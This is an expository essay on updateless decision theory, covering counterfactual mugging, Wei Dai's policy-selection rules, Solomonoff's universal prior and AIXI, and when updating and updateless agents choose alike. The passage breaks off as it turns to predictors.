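# Universal and simplicity priors in updateless policy choice

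## Choosing a whole policy from a fixed prior

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know which world it is in. In the usual Bayesian approach, the agent starts with a prior, a set of weights on the ways the world might be. It revises those weights whenever it observes something and takes the act that looks best on the revised weights. In updateless decision theory, the agent never revises its prior. It uses the prior once to rank complete plans of action, then follows the best plan whatever it observes. Wei Dai first described the idea in 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality.

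In many ordinary problems, an agent that chooses a whole policy from a fixed prior acts the same way as one that updates on evidence before each choice. Their choices differ when something in the world, such as a good predictor, responds to what an agent would do in situations that may never occur. The prior also matters more for an updateless agent, because it uses its original weights for as long as it runs, while a Bayesian who updates may overcome a poor prior by learning.

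### Two procedures

An agent acts, receives a percept (whatever it sees, including any reward), and acts again. A history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history the agent might see, including the many it will never meet. A chess player who wrote down in advance a reply to every possible sequence of moves would have a policy. A player who works out each move at the board has not chosen a policy in advance, even if the moves turn out the same.

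The prior gives each possible world w a weight p(w), and in the simplest case the weights add up to 1. Once the agent has seen a history h, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, which favours the worlds that made h likely:

p(w | h) = p(w) · p(h | w) / Σ_v p(v) · p(h | v)

Here p(h | w) is the probability of seeing h in world w, and the sum underneath runs over all worlds v, so that the new weights again add up to 1. An updating agent chooses with these new weights. Having seen h, it takes the act a with the highest value of

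Σ_w p(w | h) · U(w, h, a)

where U(w, h, a) is the utility that world w yields if the agent takes act a at that point.

An updateless agent never computes the posterior. It gives each policy π a prior value,

V(π) = Σ_w p(w) · U(w, π)

where U(w, π) is the utility that world w yields when the agent runs π in it from start to finish. It picks the policy π* with the highest V, and after history h it does whatever π* prescribes for h.

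An updateless agent can still respond to what it observes. At a blackjack table, its policy can prescribe one bet for a strong hand and another for a weak one, and the agent uses its cards to determine which part of the policy applies. The observations do not alter the weights the agent used to choose the policy, so a world that the observations have ruled out still counts, at its original weight, in the sum that determined the choice.

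### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) gives the standard illustration. Omega, an honest being that can predict the agent's decisions, tosses a fair coin. On one outcome, it asks the agent for $100. On the other, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 had the coin landed the other way. The agent learns all this only after the toss, when Omega asks for the money.

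Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, rewrote the problem as a short computer program in which the agent starts with $100, heads brings the request and tails brings the possible reward. (Nesov had the coin the other way round, which changes nothing.) If the agent values dollars equally and Omega predicts perfectly, only two kinds of policy matter, and they leave the agent with these balances:

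| Policy | Heads (weight 1/2) | Tails (weight 1/2) | Prior value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when Omega asks | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Judged from the prior, paying is worth $4,950 more than refusing. If the coin lands heads and the agent updates, its posterior puts all its weight on the heads world, where paying leaves $0 and refusing leaves $100, so paying is worth $100 less than refusing. An updating agent therefore refuses and an updateless agent pays, although they have the same prior, utilities and information.

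Paying can be the better policy even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. Suppose Omega predicts correctly with probability r, for payers and refusers alike. Judged from the prior, the expected value of paying exceeds that of refusing by 5,000 · (2r − 1) − 50 dollars, which is positive when r exceeds 50.5%. The threshold is this low because the reward is a hundred times the payment.

People in this dispute accept both numbers but disagree about which should determine whether the agent pays. Nesov put the case against paying strongly: the coin has landed, the agent will never see the $10,000, and it will have no further dealings with Omega. He also ruled out an easy reason to pay. An agent that knew of the game in advance could sign a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it ever refused Omega, and paying would then be cheaper even after heads. But this agent did not know in advance,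 so whether Omega gets the $100 depends only on what Nesov calls "your ritual of cognition".

In the discussion under *Counterfactual Mugging*, one commenter defended paying on the grounds that, before the toss, anyone would want to be the sort of person who pays, and that being that sort of person just means paying when asked. Another replied that the toss is over and that nothing the agent does now can raise its chance of the reward. The reply is correct about what the agent can cause, but it leaves open why an agent should follow a rule that, a minute earlier, it would have paid money to be rid of.

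LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* treats this as a case of dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent given the chance to commit early strictly prefers a different choice from the one it would make in the moment. The two leading theories, causal and evidential decision theory, are both dynamically inconsistent here, though at different times. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they cause. A causal agent will promise to pay if it gets the offer before Omega examines it, because the promise then affects the prediction. If the offer comes after the examination, it refuses, even if it has not yet heard how the coin fell. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by what they are evidence for, and on the usual reading an evidential agent treats its own choice as evidence of what Omega predicted. It will promise to pay at any time until it hears the result, and after that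 it refuses.

An updateless agent gives the same answer before and after it learns how the coin landed, and it needs no contract to hold it to that answer. The main arguments for updatelessness are this consistency and the thought that an inconsistent agent able to rewrite itself would have reason to do so. However, an updateless agent that learns the coin landed heads gives away $100 and gets nothing for it in the only world it will ever inhabit. Its only justification is a calculation it made with weights it now has reason to think wrong.

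### From single outputs to whole mappings

Dai's 2009 post started from a single choice of output rather than a whole policy. In it, a decision algorithm S receives an input X, which represents all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. Dai treated possible worlds as programs, some of which call S as a subroutine, so the consequences of a choice are how those programs would run if S returned Y on input X. Programs that contain a logical equivalent of S count as well, since how they run also depends on what S returns. In the heads program of the counterfactual mugging, S itself receives the request. In the tails program, Omega's prediction routine computes what S would have returned, so a single output determines how both programs run.

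Dai's design gives S a list of programs and a utility function over the ways those programs might run. When an agent's preferences about what happens in one program do not depend on what happens in another, the list and the utility function reduce to a probability distribution over programs and a utility for each program's run, which gives the weighted sum above. S uses what Dai called a "mathematical intuition" to predict how the programs would respond to each output. This subroutine assigns probabilities to logical facts S has not worked out. Dai did not say how to build it, and he called the use of expected utility for logical uncertainty a placeholder.

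A short formal note by McAllister, *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the resulting rule. For an input X, the algorithm scores every possible output Y by

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

and returns the output with the highest score. E stands for a complete record of how all the programs run, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the mathematical intuition gives to that record if S returns Y on input X. The input tells S which of its outputs is at issue. Nowhere does the rule discard the worlds in which X does not occur.

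Dai pointed out that S usually does not need to discard programs that never call it with input X. If such a program's course does not otherwise depend on S's answer, it adds the same amount to the score of every output, so S can leave it out of the comparison without setting its weight to zero and rescaling the rest. He also gave an example in which the best policy matches ordinary Bayesian behaviour. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. The best rule, averaged over all possible orders of the balls, is to state the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left, which is what a Bayesian would state after updating on the draws so far. With that rule the total score is the same in every order, about −7.98 in base 2, because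 the probabilities given to the ten colours drawn always multiply to 1/252.

Dai himself found a weakness in his 2009 rule. It chooses the best output for the current input without ensuring that this output fits with those it would choose for other inputs. A simple example on LessWrong shows how they may conflict. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The same person also simulates what the agent would have said had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. Suppose that the agent sees heads, thinks its tails counterpart would say "$20" with probability q, and takes its own answer to carry no information about the other. Asking for $20 is then worth 20q and asking for $10 is worth 10(1 − q), so the agent asks for $10 whenever q is below one third. If its counterpart reasons in the same way, the answers match and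 the agent gets $10 when it could have had $20.

Dai's 2010 post, *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*, describes a game in which two identical agents with the same preferences receive different inputs and do well only if they return different outputs. Dai could not see how either agent would achieve this by reasoning that the other thinks as it does, since that reasoning suggests returning the same output. Whether the 2009 rule fails in such a game depends on what its mathematical intuition predicts about the other agent. Other contributors thought the rule would succeed with a suitable intuition, but the rule itself does not guarantee success.

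Dai's repair was to put the input aside at first. The revised algorithm, which he named UDT1.1, goes through every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and scores each mapping as a whole. In McAllister's notation the score of a mapping f is

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

The algorithm finds the best mapping f* before it uses any input, and on receiving X it returns f*(X). The coin game has four possible mappings. Always asking for $10 is worth $10, always asking for $20 is worth $20, and the two that mix the answers are worth nothing. Choosing a mapping sets both answers at once, so the agent no longer has to match its counterpart's choice. In counterfactual mugging the old and new rules give the same result, since only the answer to "heads" affects any payoff.

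A policy maps inputs to outputs, and here the inputs are histories. V(π) is the 2010 rule written for the case in which each world has its own weight and its own utility. Choosing a policy this way is demanding because the agent must decide in advance what to do in every situation it could conceivably meet.

### The weights

In the mugging, the weights come from a fair coin specified in the problem. Another LessWrong post from 2009, *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, still asked readers who would pay where the two probabilities of one half in their calculation came from. The immediate answer is that Omega told them the coin was fair. Outside thought experiments, the weights usually aren't given, and the choice of policy can depend on them.

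One of the comments under *Counterfactual Mugging* introduces a second being, No-mega, who pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and asks for nothing. The agent has a box from which No-mega comes out with probability p. Otherwise Omega comes out and plays the usual game. With the mugging's payoffs, a policy of paying is worth 4,950 · (1 − p) dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000 · p dollars, so paying is better only while p is below about 33%. Suppose p is one half, Omega comes out, the coin shows heads, and Omega asks for its $100. The agent can see that it has not met No-mega, but an updateless agent still refuses, because from the prior refusing was worth $5,000 and paying only $2,475. Had p been one tenth, the same agent would have paid in the same encounter. Another commenter objected to this, asking why anyone would use an old prior instead of a current posterior.

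An updateless agent needs a weight for every world before it has seen anything, and it never revises those weights. A real agent's prior must also cover far more than one box. Dai's 2009 design takes the list of programs and their weights as given, so whoever writes the agent has to provide them. He suggested a very wide default for the list, every structure that exists mathematically, because nobody can rule out that all such structures are real. That list doesn't come with obvious probabilities, as a fair coin does. One proposal is to weight each world by the length of its shortest description, and there are others.

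## How a universal prior weights possible worlds

Weighting worlds by the length of their descriptions requires a language for the descriptions. Algorithmic information theory, the mathematical study of program length, uses binary programs for a Turing machine, a model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes by fixed rules. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that with the right program they can imitate any other. Whoever sets up the prior picks one universal machine as the reference machine and measures every length on it. Picking a different universal machine would change the lengths by at most a constant number of bits, though the constant may be large.

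### Weights from program lengths

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine print x and halt. A string of a million ones has low complexity, since a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself.

A program q of length ℓ(q) gets the weight 2^−ℓ(q), which is the chance that someone who tossed a fair coin for each bit would write q. Each extra bit halves the weight:

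| Program | Length | Weight | Weight relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 |
| B | 13 bits | 1/8,192 | 1/8 |
| C | 20 bits | 1/1,048,576 | 1/1,024 |

An updateless agent keeps these ratios whatever it sees. If a policy loses the agent one unit of utility in the world that A produces and gains utility only in C's world, the gain must exceed 1,024 units for the policy to be worthwhile. If the gain is in B's world instead, it need only exceed 8 units.

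Several programs may print the same thing, so the probability of an observation is a sum. Ray Solomonoff, who proposed this prior in 1964, asked how likely the machine's output is to begin with a string x when coin tosses supply its input:

M(x) = Σ_{q : U(q) begins with x} 2^−ℓ(q)

Here U is the reference machine, and its programs may run for ever. The sum counts each program only up to the last bit U has read when it finishes writing x, so it does not count a program's longer extensions separately. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) connects the formula with Ockham's razor, because simpler explanations get more weight, and with Epicurus's principle of multiple explanations, because every explanation that fits the data gets some weight.

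Suppose A, B and C are the only programs that print 0110, although on a real universal machine infinitely many would. Then M(0110) is 1,153/1,048,576, or about 0.11%. A supplies 88.8% of that, B 11.1% and C less than 0.1%. Long programs can still matter if there are enough of them, since 1,024 programs of C's length together weigh as much as A.

Now let A print a 1 next and B a 0, while C keeps running without printing anything more. In units of C's weight, M(0110) is 1,153, M(01101) is 1,024 and M(01100) is 128. An ordinary probability would divide all 1,153 units between the two continuations, but here one unit goes to neither. M is therefore a semimeasure, a probability assignment that may lose weight as strings grow longer. No general procedure can tell whether a running program will ever print again, so programs like C can't simply be excluded. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence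 of Universal Priors*, prove that M loses weight at every string. For any string x, some programs run another program that prints x and stop right after x, so their weight counts toward M(x) but toward neither continuation.

The lost weight can affect the choice of policy. Leike's formula for a policy's value adds up rewards only over percepts that arrive, so a world that stops producing percepts adds no further reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this is as bad as the worst possible future, but subtracting 1 from every reward makes it as good as the best. With an ordinary probability measure, the subtraction would leave the optimal policies unchanged. Solomonoff corrected for the lost weight by rescaling the weights at each step so that a history's continuations together have the same weight as the history. In the example, this gives 8/9 to a 1 and 1/9 to a 0.

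### Coin tosses and mixtures

The same prior can be built from an explicit list of hypotheses. List every semimeasure that some program can approximate from below, and call them ν₁, ν₂ and so on. One may describe a fair coin, another the digits of π. Give each a positive weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and take the average:

ξ(x) = Σ_i wᵢ · νᵢ(x)

This is a universal mixture if some program can also approximate the weights from below. The hypotheses may involve chance, so one short program can represent a whole random process.

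Wood and colleagues show that this construction and Solomonoff's coin tosses produce the same class of priors, apart from the value they give to the empty string. On the usual kind of universal machine, every program that produces output consists of a code naming some machine Tᵢ, followed by the input that Tᵢ reads. Grouping the programs in Solomonoff's sum by their codes turns the sum into a mixture in which Tᵢ's hypothesis has weight 2 to the minus the length of Tᵢ's code. Conversely, for any universal mixture, they construct a universal machine whose coin-toss prior equals it.

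Mathematicians already knew that coin-toss priors and mixture priors agree up to constant factors. The newer result shows that the two classes contain the same priors, but on a single reference machine the coin-toss prior and the mixture with weights 2^−K(ν) may still differ by a constant factor. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) adds that every such prior can be obtained from one standard list of hypotheses by changing only the weights, so choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing weights for that list.

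### Strings, environments and whole worlds

The programs discussed so far print strings, and an agent that merely watches a string can only predict it. Choosing policies requires a prior over something the agent can affect. Marcus Hutter and Wei Dai each supplied such an object, and the two objects differ in how much a policy can change.

| What a program describes | What the program takes in | What the agent's policy can change |
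|---|---|---|
| A string of observations (Solomonoff) | Nothing from the agent | How well the agent's predictions score |
| An environment (Hutter) | The agent's actions, one at a time | The percepts that follow the actions it takes |
| A whole world (Dai) | Nothing from outside, because the agent is a subroutine | Every part of the run that depends on what the agent would do on any input |

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), Hutter defines an environment as a program q that answers each action with a percept, where a percept includes a numerical reward. The weight is again 2^−ℓ(q). An agent that will act for m steps, and has reached step k, chooses

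a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{e_k} max_{a_{k+1}} Σ_{e_{k+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_k + … + r_m) · Σ_{q : q(a_1…a_m) = e_1…e_m} 2^−ℓ(q)

The last sum is the total weight of the programs that would output exactly the percepts e_1 to e_m when given the actions a_1 to a_m. The agent multiplies that weight by the rewards still to come, averages over the percepts, which it cannot control, and maximises over its actions. The averaging and maximising alternate in time order because the agent sees each percept before choosing its next action. Hutter named this agent AIXI. Leike's version replaces the fixed lifetime with a discount on later rewards, so AIXI becomes the agent that maximises expected discounted reward under a universal mixture of environments. No program can compute the weights exactly, so no computer can run AIXI in full.

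Leike calls this arrangement dualistic because the agent stands outside the environment and influences it only through its actions. He notes that this suits an algorithm playing chess but often doesn't fit real-world agents, which are part of the environment and run on its physics. In counterfactual mugging, the agent is rewarded after tails only if it would have paid after heads. A program in Hutter's format cannot implement this rule, because it receives only the actions the agent has taken, and after tails those are the same whether or not the agent would have paid.

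Dai's format has room for the difference, because Omega's prediction routine is itself part of the world program. If P is such a program and U(P, π) the utility of its run when the agent follows policy π, a universal prior ranks policies by

V(π) = Σ_P 2^−ℓ(P) · U(P, π)

This is the previous section's formula for prior value with program lengths supplying the weights.

### Why an updateless agent might start from this prior

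In early online discussions of updateless decision theory, one participant took the agent's fixed weights, in the most general case, to be Solomonoff's prior. Such a general prior is useful because the usual ways of finding a prior work only for particular problems. Hutter grants that symmetry and maximum entropy often determine the prior in statistical physics, but holds that only Ockham's razor is general enough to assign prior probabilities in every situation.

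Some preference for short programs is unavoidable. If weights add up to at most 1, no more than 1,024 programs can each weigh 1/1,024 or more, so all but finitely many must weigh less. The same holds for any other positive threshold, so the weights in an infinite list must approach zero. But this argument doesn't constrain how a prior ranks any finite set of programs. A prior could still give C a thousand times the weight of A. The particular weights 2^−ℓ(q) need further support, and their defenders usually cite coverage, dominance and bounded error.

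A universal prior gives every computable world some positive weight, but it leaves out worlds that no program can compute or approximate. A Bayesian who updates can never raise a weight of zero, whatever the evidence. An updateless agent has no reason to prepare for a world of weight zero, because that world adds nothing to any policy's prior value. A world with a very small positive weight, such as 2^−1000, can still determine what the best policy prescribes after histories that only this world produces, provided that the prescription doesn't affect what happens in any other world. If it also affects a much simpler world, the simpler world usually determines the choice.

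Dominance compares the universal prior with its rivals. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states it as

M(x) ≥ 2^−K(ρ) · ρ(x)

for every string x and every semimeasure ρ that a program can approximate from below. The proof is short: M is equal to a sum that contains a multiple of ρ, and dropping the other terms can only make it smaller. If a rival prior takes 20 bits to describe, M gives every string at least about a millionth of the probability that the rival gives it.

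Even a factor of a million gives a good guarantee for prediction. Suppose a 20-bit program generates an endless string of zeros and ones, and a predictor always names the bit to which M gives the higher probability. Whenever the predictor is wrong, M gave the true bit a probability of at most one half, so the weight M gives to the string so far falls by at least half. Dominance keeps that weight from falling below 2^−20, so the predictor can make at most 20 mistakes, however long the string. Leike gives this halving argument for any dominating predictor. His more general formula gives a limit of about 1.4 mistakes per bit of program, or 28 here.

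If the source involves chance, even someone who knows it will make mistakes, and the bound limits the excess. Hutter's version says that if μ is the true distribution and L_μ the expected loss of a predictor who knows μ, with each mistake costing 1, the universal predictor's expected loss exceeds L_μ by at most

2 ln 2 · K(μ) + 2 √(L_μ · ln 2 · K(μ))

If a source takes 20 bits to describe, by the time an informed predictor has made 10,000 mistakes on average, the universal predictor will have made at most about 772 more. As the run lengthens, these extra mistakes shrink toward zero as a share of the total. This result gives the prior much of its reputation.

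Dominance constrains policy choice much less than it constrains prediction. With nonnegative rewards, a policy's value under the mixture is at least the weight of an environment times the policy's value in that environment, but this lower bound says little about which policy ranks highest. Suppose one prior gives A's world 8/9 and B's world 1/9, while another reverses the figures. Each dominates the other with a factor of 1/8, so as predictors they differ by only a few mistakes. Now suppose that one instruction must serve both worlds, and that the agent can earn a unit of utility in A's world or in B's but not in both. The best policy earns the unit in A's world under the first prior and in B's world under the second. In prediction, the effect of the constant shrinks over time, but here the constant can reverse the ranking of policies.

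No error bound like the one for prediction can hold for agents whose actions change what happens next, as Hutter says. Two simple environments show why. In one, going left at the first step earns a reward of 1 at every later step, and going right earns nothing ever after. In the other, the rewards are reversed. Both have short programs, and whichever way the agent goes first, it gets no reward in one of them. A wrong prediction doesn't change the rest of the string, but a wrong first move here loses more reward the longer the agent lives.

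Hutter relied instead on a weaker property, Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. Leike later proved that every policy has this property in the class of all computable environments, so it gives no reason to prefer any of them. He also proved that as AIXI's history grows, its estimate of the future value of its own policy converges to the true value. This result does not cover actions AIXI does not take, and AIXI may keep to a poor policy because it never tries a better one.

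Solomonoff's bound also presupposes updating, since it covers predictions made from M after conditioning on the string so far. An updateless agent can still benefit from it when its only task is to predict a string that its predictions do not affect. Its best policy is then to make the same predictions as an updating predictor after each possible beginning of the string, as in Dai's urn example, so the bound covers it too. The bound gives no guarantee where the two agents choose differently.

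## Why updateless and updating agents agree when nothing predicts them

An updating agent revises its weights after every percept and an updateless agent never does, yet they choose the same acts in a large class of problems. A small betting problem shows why.

### A bet after a signal

The world is either A or B, with prior weights 0.8 and 0.2. The agent sees one signal, which is either g or n, and then bets on A or on B. It wins 1 unit if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. Signal g appears with probability 0.9 in A and 0.3 in B. There are four policies:

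| Bet after g | Bet after n | Chance of winning in A | Chance of winning in B | Prior value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| A | B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.86 |
| B | A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.14 |
| B | B | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

An updateless agent picks the second policy before it sees anything. An updating agent waits for the signal, then multiplies each world's prior weight by the probability of that signal in that world. For g, the products are 0.72 for A and 0.06 for B, so A has a posterior of 0.72/0.78 = 0.923 and the agent bets on A. For n, the products are 0.08 and 0.14, so B has a posterior of 0.14/0.22 = 0.636 and the agent bets on B.

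Both agents use the same four products. The updating agent compares the two for the signal it saw, and the updateless agent makes both comparisons in advance. The prior value of the best policy is the sum of the larger product from each comparison, 0.72 + 0.14 = 0.86.

### The general argument

Suppose that the agent acts once, after a history h. The prior probability of that history is P(h) = Σ_w p(w) · p(h | w), which is also the denominator in Bayes' rule. The prior value of a policy is then

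V(π) = Σ_w p(w) Σ_h p(h | w) · U(w, h, π(h)) = Σ_h P(h) · [ Σ_w p(w | h) · U(w, h, π(h)) ]

The second form follows from the first because Bayes' rule makes p(w) · p(h | w) equal to P(h) · p(w | h). An updating agent maximises the expression in square brackets after seeing h. Each history has its own term, which depends on the policy only through the act π(h), and P(h) does not depend on the policy. An updateless agent can therefore maximise the total by choosing the best act for each history separately, and an updating agent does the same for the one history it sees.

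Dividing by P(h) turns the products into probabilities that add up to 1, but it divides the score of every act after h by the same number, so it cannot change their order. An updateless agent can skip the division and score an act a by

Σ_w p(w) · p(h | w) · U(w, h, a)

The weight p(w) never changes, but a world that would rarely have produced h has little influence on the act the policy prescribes after h. An agent that chooses its policy from a fixed prior can therefore still learn from evidence. Suppose the agent in the betting problem sees two independent signals before it bets, and both are n. The prior weight times the probability of these signals is 0.8 · 0.01 = 0.008 for A and 0.2 · 0.49 = 0.098 for B. The prior favoured A by four to one, but these products favour B by about twelve to one, so the policy prescribes betting on B. In problems of this kind, a poor prior harms an updateless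 agent no more than it harms an updating agent that starts from the same prior.

With several acts, the history the agent reaches depends on what it did earlier, so the proof needs more care. For any step t, the prior value of a policy splits into

V(π) = (expected reward before step t) + Σ_h P(h) · V(π | h)

where the sum runs over the histories that π can reach by step t, and V(π | h) is the posterior expected reward from then on. P(h) now uses the probability that each world produces the percepts in h when the agent takes the actions in h.

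Suppose a policy has the highest prior value, but after some history h that it reaches with positive probability, another plan would do better. Switching to that plan after h and all its continuations leaves the earlier rewards, the probability of h, and every other term in the sum unchanged. The prior value therefore rises by P(h) times the improvement, which contradicts the assumption that it was already highest. So the best policy judged from the prior is also the best after every history it can reach.

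The converse follows by working backwards. Let σ be the policy made up of an updating agent's choices over a lifetime of m steps, and let π be any other policy. Replacing π's last act after each history with σ's cannot lower π's prior value, because σ's last act has the highest posterior expected reward. The same is true at step m − 1, where σ's act is best given what σ will do at step m. After m rounds of replacement, π has become σ without its value ever falling, so no policy has a higher prior value than σ. If two acts tie, the updating and updateless agents may choose differently, but their policies have the same prior value.

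### The urn and AIXI

Dai's urn of five red and five white balls, from *Towards a New Decision Theory*, fits this argument. The chance that the first ball is red is 1/2, and four of the nine remaining balls are then red. If the agent states a probability q of red after that history, the term for its second prediction is

1/2 · [ 4/9 · log q + 5/9 · log(1 − q) ]

which is highest at q = 4/9. A Bayesian would state the same number after conditioning on the first draw. In Dai's sample run, the draws begin red, red, white, and the stated probabilities of red are 1/2, 4/9 and 3/8. Dai also suggested a crude way for the agent to find nearly the same answers: generate random functions from histories to predictions, work out each one's average score over the possible orders, and keep the best. This search never applies Bayes' rule, but with enough tries it is likely to find a function whose predictions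 are close to those of a Bayesian.

AIXI can also be described in two ways. The formula in the previous section computes one act at a time from the history so far, like an updating agent. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) instead defines AIXI as a policy that is optimal in the universal mixture, which is closer to how an updateless agent chooses. Leike proves that a policy's value in a mixture after history h is the posterior-weighted average of its values in the separate environments. Conditioning the mixture on h therefore has the same effect as updating the weight of every environment in it. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives a corresponding theorem that, for a known distribution over environments, the program with the highest expected total reward takes the same actions as the act-by-act formula.

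In the environments Hutter designed AIXI for, it therefore acts the same whether we call it updateless or updating. It can still act badly under both descriptions if its prior is bad. This happens with the dogmatic prior, which gives high probability to the agent receiving zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary policy.

Hutter's theorem is about proper probability distributions, and a universal mixture is only a semimeasure, so whether the two agents still agree depends on how they count rewards when percepts may stop. The act-by-act formula in the previous section leaves out any program that stops producing percepts before the end of the agent's life, along with the rewards it has already produced. Suppose that an agent has earned 10 units and has one act left. Act X gives 1 unit with probability 0.7, and otherwise no percept arrives. Act Y gives 0.6 for certain. At the last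 step the formula counts only future rewards, so X scores 0.7 and Y scores 0.6. Applied to whole policies at the start, the same rule multiplies the total reward by the chance that the percepts run to the end, which gives 7.7 for X and 10.6 for Y. The agent would therefore plan to take Y but then take X. Leike's value function counts each reward when it arrives, so from the start X scores 10.7 and Y scores 10.6, and X is better at both times.

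### What the argument assumes

The proof requires an agent that remembers everything it has seen and done. Leike builds this in by making the whole history the input to a policy. If two points in the same run look alike to the agent, one choice governs both, and the agent can't improve its act at one point while leaving the other alone. The puzzle of the absent-minded driver is an example. A driver will pass two identical exits and cannot remember at either one whether it is the first. Leaving at the first exit pays 0, leaving at the second pays 4, and driving past both pays 1. If the driver continues at each exit with probability c, the plan is worth

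4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c²

which is highest at c = 2/3. With this plan the driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so on arriving at an exit, the driver might assign a probability of 3/5 to its being the first. If the driver keeps that probability fixed and chooses c again for the rest of the trip, the best value is 1/3. If the driver instead assumes that the choice affects only the present exit, and that c is 2/3 at the other, every value of c is equally good. The driver then has no reason to abandon the plan but no reason to keep to it either.

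The agent must also value future rewards consistently. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, call an agent time inconsistent if it plans an act for a certain percept, receives exactly that percept, and then does something else. This can happen because of how the agent discounts, meaning how it weights rewards by when they arrive. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, cite the finding that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Weighting a reward that is d days away by 1/(1 + 0.2d) produces this reversal. The $110 is worth 15.3 and the $100 is worth 14.3 when the payments are a month away, but 91.7 and 100 when the $100 is available today.

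Lattimore and Hutter prove exactly when discounting is time consistent. Let d_t^k be the weight that the agent gives at step k to a reward at step t. Its plans stay fixed in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a constant α_k with

d_t^k = α_k · d_t^1 for all t ≥ k

The constant multiplies the value of every policy equally, so it drops out of the comparison just as P(h) does. If no such constant exists, the agent's relative weights for some two later dates have changed, and for some reward sizes its preference between a reward on one date and a reward on the other will switch. When the weight depends only on the delay, the only time-consistent discounting is geometric, in which each further step multiplies the weight by the same factor. A fixed lifetime is also time-consistent, because its weights depend on the date and not on the delay.

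An agent that always looks the same number of steps ahead is not time consistent, and it can do very badly. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can move up to collect a reward or move right to wait for a larger one, and the rewards are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. An agent that counts only the present step and the next one prefers to wait for 2/3 at the first step and for 3/4 at the second, and it never collects anything. An agent with a geometric discount factor of 0.9 collects 3/4 at the third step. An updateless agent that chose a whole policy using the first agent's initial weights would collect 2/3 at the second step. It would earn more than its updating counterpart, although the environment contains no predictor and nothing is uncertain. It would be indifferent to everything after that step, since its weights for later steps are zero.

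Looking a fixed distance ahead seldom does this much harm. Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs commonly search to a fixed depth and that this rarely seems to hurt their play, presumably because most games don't reward endless delay. They also prove that slight inconsistency, such as rounding errors in geometric discounting, can harm the agent only a little.

A third requirement is that the agent have a single prior and rank policies by expected utility. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) studies agents that have a set of priors and judge each option by its worst expected value over the set. Suppose an urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportion, and the priors give red any probability from 1/4 to 5/12. The agent will learn whether the drawn ball is yellow. If it is, the agent receives 1 unit. If it isn't,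 the agent bets on black or red and receives 1 unit if the bet is correct. Before the draw, planning to bet on red is worth 2/3 under every prior, because red and yellow balls together make up two thirds of the urn. Planning to bet on black is worth only 7/12 in the worst case. Once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow and updates every prior by Bayes' rule, the worst-case probability is 4/9 for black and 3/7 for red, so the agent switches to black.

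The proof fails here because the worst prior for a policy depends on the policy's payoffs after every history, including those that did not occur, so the prior value is no longer a sum of separate terms. Hanany and Klibanoff construct update rules that keep to the original plan, but these rules must consider the problem the agent faced and the choice it made before the news arrived. In *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs*, Galanis (2019) states the general dilemma that agents whose preferences are sensitive to this kind of ambiguity must give up either dynamic consistency or consequentialism, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen.

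Hanany and Klibanoff show that the converse also holds for expected utility with a single prior. If an agent's later preferences come from a probability distribution and always respect its earlier plans, that distribution must be the Bayesian posterior. In the betting problem, an agent that gave B a probability of 0.55 after n, instead of the correct 0.636, would still place the right bet. But it would refuse a ticket priced at 0.6 that pays 1 unit if the world is B. The best policy from the prior buys the ticket after n, for an expected gain of 0.14 − 0.22 · 0.6 = 0.008.

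Neither result covers histories of probability zero. Such a history adds zero to the prior value whatever the policy prescribes after it, so the prior value does not determine what the agent should do there. Under a universal prior, every finite sequence of percepts has positive probability given the right actions, so a history has probability zero only if the policy would not take the actions in it. If AIXI planned to go left and a fault made it go right, the updating formula would still determine its next action, but a policy with the highest prior value could prescribe anything. Leike's definition of an optimal policy removes this freedom by requiring the highest value after every history, including those the policy would never reach. A policy whose prior value is only close to the highest has more freedom, since it can also act badly after an improbable history without losing much prior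 value.

Finally, the environment must respond only to the agent's actions. In the proof, changing what the policy does after h leaves the probability and value of every other history unchanged. Environments in Hutter's format meet this condition, but counterfactual mugging does not.

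## What changes when the world contains predictors or copies of the agent

A predictor breaks the proof that updating and updateless agents make the same choices, because what the predictor does on one branch depends on what the agent would do on another.

### The step that fails

With a predictor in the world, the probability of a history depends on the whole policy, so the prior value becomes

V(π) = Σ_w p(w) Σ_h p(h | w, π) · U(w, h, π(h))

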